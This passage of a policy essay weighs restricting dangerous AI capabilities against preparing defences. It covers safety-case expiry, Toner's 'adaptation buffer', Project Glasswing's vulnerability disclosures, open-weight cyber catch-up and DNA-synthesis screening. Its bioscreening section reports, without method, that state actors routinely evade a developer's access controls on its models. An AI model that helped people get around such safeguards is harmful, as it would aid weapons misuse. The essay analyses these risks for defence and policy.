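| Action on expiry | Goemans and colleagues | Withdraw the reassurance until someone repeats the tests |

An analyst filling in the record would have found the argument's main weakness without knowing the future. The evidence of necessity covered only the government, but people could easily have taken the reassurance to cover the former partner too. The analyst would also have been prompted to ask whether the 2019 method was likely to extend from small still images to video.

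The one-year expiry date is a judgement. An analyst with good measurements could calculate the date from the expiry formula, then move it earlier to allow for an unexpected discovery. If the measurements are poor, the analyst should choose an early date, since an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than relying on a false reassurance.

An expired argument may still be true. Barrett and colleagues use a method in which a claim counts as "unsupported" while a doubt about it is unresolved, and so does every claim that depends on it. If this rule were applied to expiry dates, a developer could no longer cite the old bottleneck as a reason to keep a model available once the date passed, even if nobody had shown that the bottleneck was gone.

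Someone has to decide in advance what happens when a safety case expires. Goemans and colleagues want developers to have one protocol for revising the safety case and another for taking a model offline quickly if the case is failing. They also warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a successful product. A company that waits until the expiry date to choose its response will be choosing when a shutdown would cost it the most. A developer can't shut down an open-weight model after release, so it has to choose its response before publishing the weights.

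## Protecting a bottleneck or preparing for its loss

If the scarcity of a resource is preventing a harm, governments and companies can try to keep the resource scarce. For example, they can limit who may use an AI model, control exports of computer chips, or require suppliers to check their customers. Or they can assume that the scarcity will end and use the remaining time to build defences. Most policies do some of both, so people mainly disagree about how long restriction can work and what should happen in the meantime.

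### The argument for restriction, and Toner's reply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner sets out the case for restriction. AI is getting much better at coding and scientific research, which could make it far easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people would try, society cannot reliably stop them, and even one attack could kill thousands or millions. On this argument, governments must therefore prevent wide access to such models.

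Toner accepts the first four steps but rejects the conclusion. She considers a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang an unusually clear defence of that conclusion. They propose to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and build safeguards into the models themselves. Their case is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic, because society could not adapt by learning from the first few attacks. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

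Toner's objection depends on the difference between governing frontier models and preventing misuse. The most advanced models at any given time will always need enormous computing clusters, but preventing misuse means restricting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Restriction would become more invasive and less effective every year. Export controls have the same problem. Toner thinks they can reduce the number of players able to build the largest clusters, but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

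She therefore rejects restriction as the main strategy, especially for longer than a couple of years. She proposes treating the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new security tools, plan for recovery, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

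Toner supports keeping new models private for a while because this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start sooner. She has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two. They and Toner largely agree, although keeping a capability scarce indefinitely takes far more surveillance than keeping it scarce for a year.

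The buffer now looks shorter than Toner expected, at least for hacking. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that an open-weight model from June had similar cyber capabilities to a closed model from February. That gap of about four months matches the low end of the British estimates, which ranged from four to seven months. A short buffer is bad for both policies, because restriction fails sooner and defenders have less time to adapt. Toner concedes that very fast progress could make adaptation inadequate.

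Two security specialists go further than Toner. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on tightening security. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) finds it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can turn to open models, and recommends managing the effects of misuse.

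Neither argument shows that a few months' delay is worthless. Uren's battle is unwinnable only if winning means keeping the models away from attackers permanently. Rescorla grants that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, and his conclusion is about sophisticated users, so restriction may still hold back less sophisticated ones. He also thinks that AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may do so for some time, so preparation alone may not be enough.

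### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make use of a delay in the public release of Claude Mythos Preview by giving the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It kept the model from the public because it believed that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model that could write exploits so well. The programme had about 50 initial partners (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026), including Microsoft and Cisco (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic widened access in June (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026), and by October it had merged the programme with another into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

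After one month of searching their own software, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Cornelißen points out that a company can quietly fix its own products, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners repaired.

Large companies do seem to have repaired many flaws. Besides Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when they have a fix, so the jump probably reflects repairs as well as discoveries, but it doesn't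 show how many of those repairs and discoveries depended on Mythos.

#### The open-source record

Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. The public record of this work contains two quite different counts of repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and that VulnCheck counted another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 as fixed for the same date (Anthropic, 2026).

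The table combines these figures with earlier ones from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
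| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. Another possible reason is that the ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, so it may not yet mark some repaired flaws as fixed. The ledger probably understates the repairs, as VulnCheck's own tracing of published flaws suggested, so Anthropic's higher figure is the better guide.

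Even by Anthropic's figures, repairs fell further behind reports between May and November. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unfixed tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed about 100 a month, and at that pace the backlog would take almost four years to clear even if no new reports arrived.

That estimate is too pessimistic for two reasons. More than half of the reports seem to date from after early September, so maintainers had little time to deal with them. And 3,225 reports went out without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist.

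In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: the usual 90 days for repairs had barely begun, some fixes appear without announcement, and its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic was short of labour too. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. In October it began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. This gets reports out sooner but moves the work of checking them to the maintainers.

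The reports also overstated how serious many flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the reviewed findings are real flaws, because so many turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic explains that this figure includes real flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. The percentage may therefore be accurate, but it is a poor measure of how useful the reports are to maintainers.

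#### What the time bought

In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. It then released them. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of its rival's model, but Epoch AI's cyber index also placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models from March and April.

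The delay lasted about five months. By early September, maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 421 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and some users will not have installed those fixes yet. Companies that own their code and employ people to repair it could do much more. Anthropic reports that business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. So the delay most helped organisations that already had staff to spare, and some of their repairs did not need the restricted model.

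VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally be a sign that the programme succeeded, because its purpose was to let maintainers repair flaws before attackers learned of them.

Limited access still had an advantage over both alternatives. If Anthropic had published the model in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders. Keeping the model to itself would have given the partners a five-month delay but no new tool to use during it. Z.ai's delay was only two weeks. Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so a delay of that length leaves time for little more than one round of repairs.

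Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027. The 90-day wait was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic says that other people are now rediscovering flaws more often.

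Suppose that each month somebody else has a 5 percent chance of finding a given flaw. The flaw then has an 86 percent chance of staying secret for three months. If the monthly chance of discovery rises to 30 percent, the flaw has only a 34 percent chance of staying secret for three months, but still a 70 percent chance of staying secret for one. A shorter disclosure deadline therefore makes sense when rediscovery is common, provided that maintainers can meet it. Anthropic allows more time for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

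### Screening synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order. Companies that screen orders check, before shipping, whether the DNA matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. DNA is cheap and plentiful for ordinary researchers. Screening is meant to keep dangerous DNA scarce among people who should not have it, so this bottleneck lasts only as long as companies and governments maintain it.

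The main US rules on screening synthetic DNA orders grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Under a framework published in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. At the end of 2025 no federal law required every supplier to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

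Critics of this approach mostly object to its coverage. Conditions on research funding reach suppliers only through some of their customers. Voluntary schemes depend on each company's goodwill and put careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Rules also differ between countries, although companies ship DNA across borders. All three objections support a common legal duty for suppliers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, September 2026) describes US oversight of high-risk biology as a "patchwork of laws and government agencies".

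Screening has a major advantage over restricting a model because a supplier can check each new order, and mistakenly supplying one customer does not supply all the others. Screening also does not depend on which AI model a customer has used, so it still works when a new open-weight model comes out.

Checks by suppliers can also back up the limits on models, which do not always hold. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. The company did not regard these cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". A supplier could still stop a dangerous project after those controls fail, though a state may be able to make what it needs itself.

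How much screening protects people depends partly on how hard laboratory skills are to learn, which is disputed. If basic skills are as easy to learn as SecureBio's researchers believe, safety has to depend more on controlling materials. Toner includes screening in her list of defences, so the two policies overlap. People who expect knowledge and models to spread can still support limits on supplies.

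### When each policy makes sense

Delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time. Suppose defences against an attack take 12 months to build, and restriction can keep the capability to carry it out from attackers for five months.

| Policy | Months in which attackers have the capability and defences are not ready |
|---|---|
| No restriction, defenders start at once | 12 |
| Restriction, defenders start when it ends | 12 |
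| Restriction, defenders start at once | 7 |
| Restriction, defenders start at once and need only four months | 0 |

In the second row, the harm arrives five months later but is no smaller. In the last row, the fifth month of restriction achieves nothing, yet it still burdens legitimate users. A government or company that restricts access should therefore say what defenders need to finish before the restriction ends.

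The speed of defence varies, even within a single field. A company can patch its own web service in days, while a power plant may take far longer to replace its control software. Some biological defences, such as vaccines that work against many pathogens, take years to develop. A five-month delay therefore helps the web company but does little for a vaccine programme.

The severity of a single failure matters as much as the speed. If each exposed month in the example carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster, the total chance is 11.4 percent over 12 months and 6.8 percent over seven. That reduction might not justify keeping a useful tool from everyone else if the attack would only set a company back by a week. But a 6.8 percent chance of an attack that could start a pandemic is still intolerable, so people have good reason to keep the restriction for as long as it works. This favours lasting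 checks on biological materials. For most software, where victims can usually recover, a short delay followed by wide access for defenders makes more sense, though software that runs hospitals or power grids deserves more caution.

A restriction that cannot last is a poor substitute for defence, even when the stakes are high. An analyst can use the expiry formula to estimate how long a restriction will last, but for a closed model, the best open-weight model's lag behind it is usually a better guide. If that lag is five months and the defences take three years to build, restriction alone leaves most of the danger in place. Defenders then have to start building before the capability exists, which is why Toner wants better forecasts.

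Restrictions often burden people who did not choose them. Screening adds expense for suppliers and delays for laboratories, but most customers still get their DNA. Limits on Mythos were harder on organisations left out of the programme, such as small software companies and local hospitals. They benefited when a partner repaired software they used, but they could not use the model to search their own systems. In October, Kovacs reported that Anthropic had brought in 11 companies to help defend industrial systems, six months after the first partners got access.

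Preparation also takes work, and in open-source software volunteers did most of it. Anthropic offers maintainers free scans, suggested patches and, for those who qualify, six months' free use of Claude. These tools save time, but someone still has to decide whether a report is right and whether a patch will break something else. A company that restricts a model to give defenders time can help them use that time well by paying for this work.
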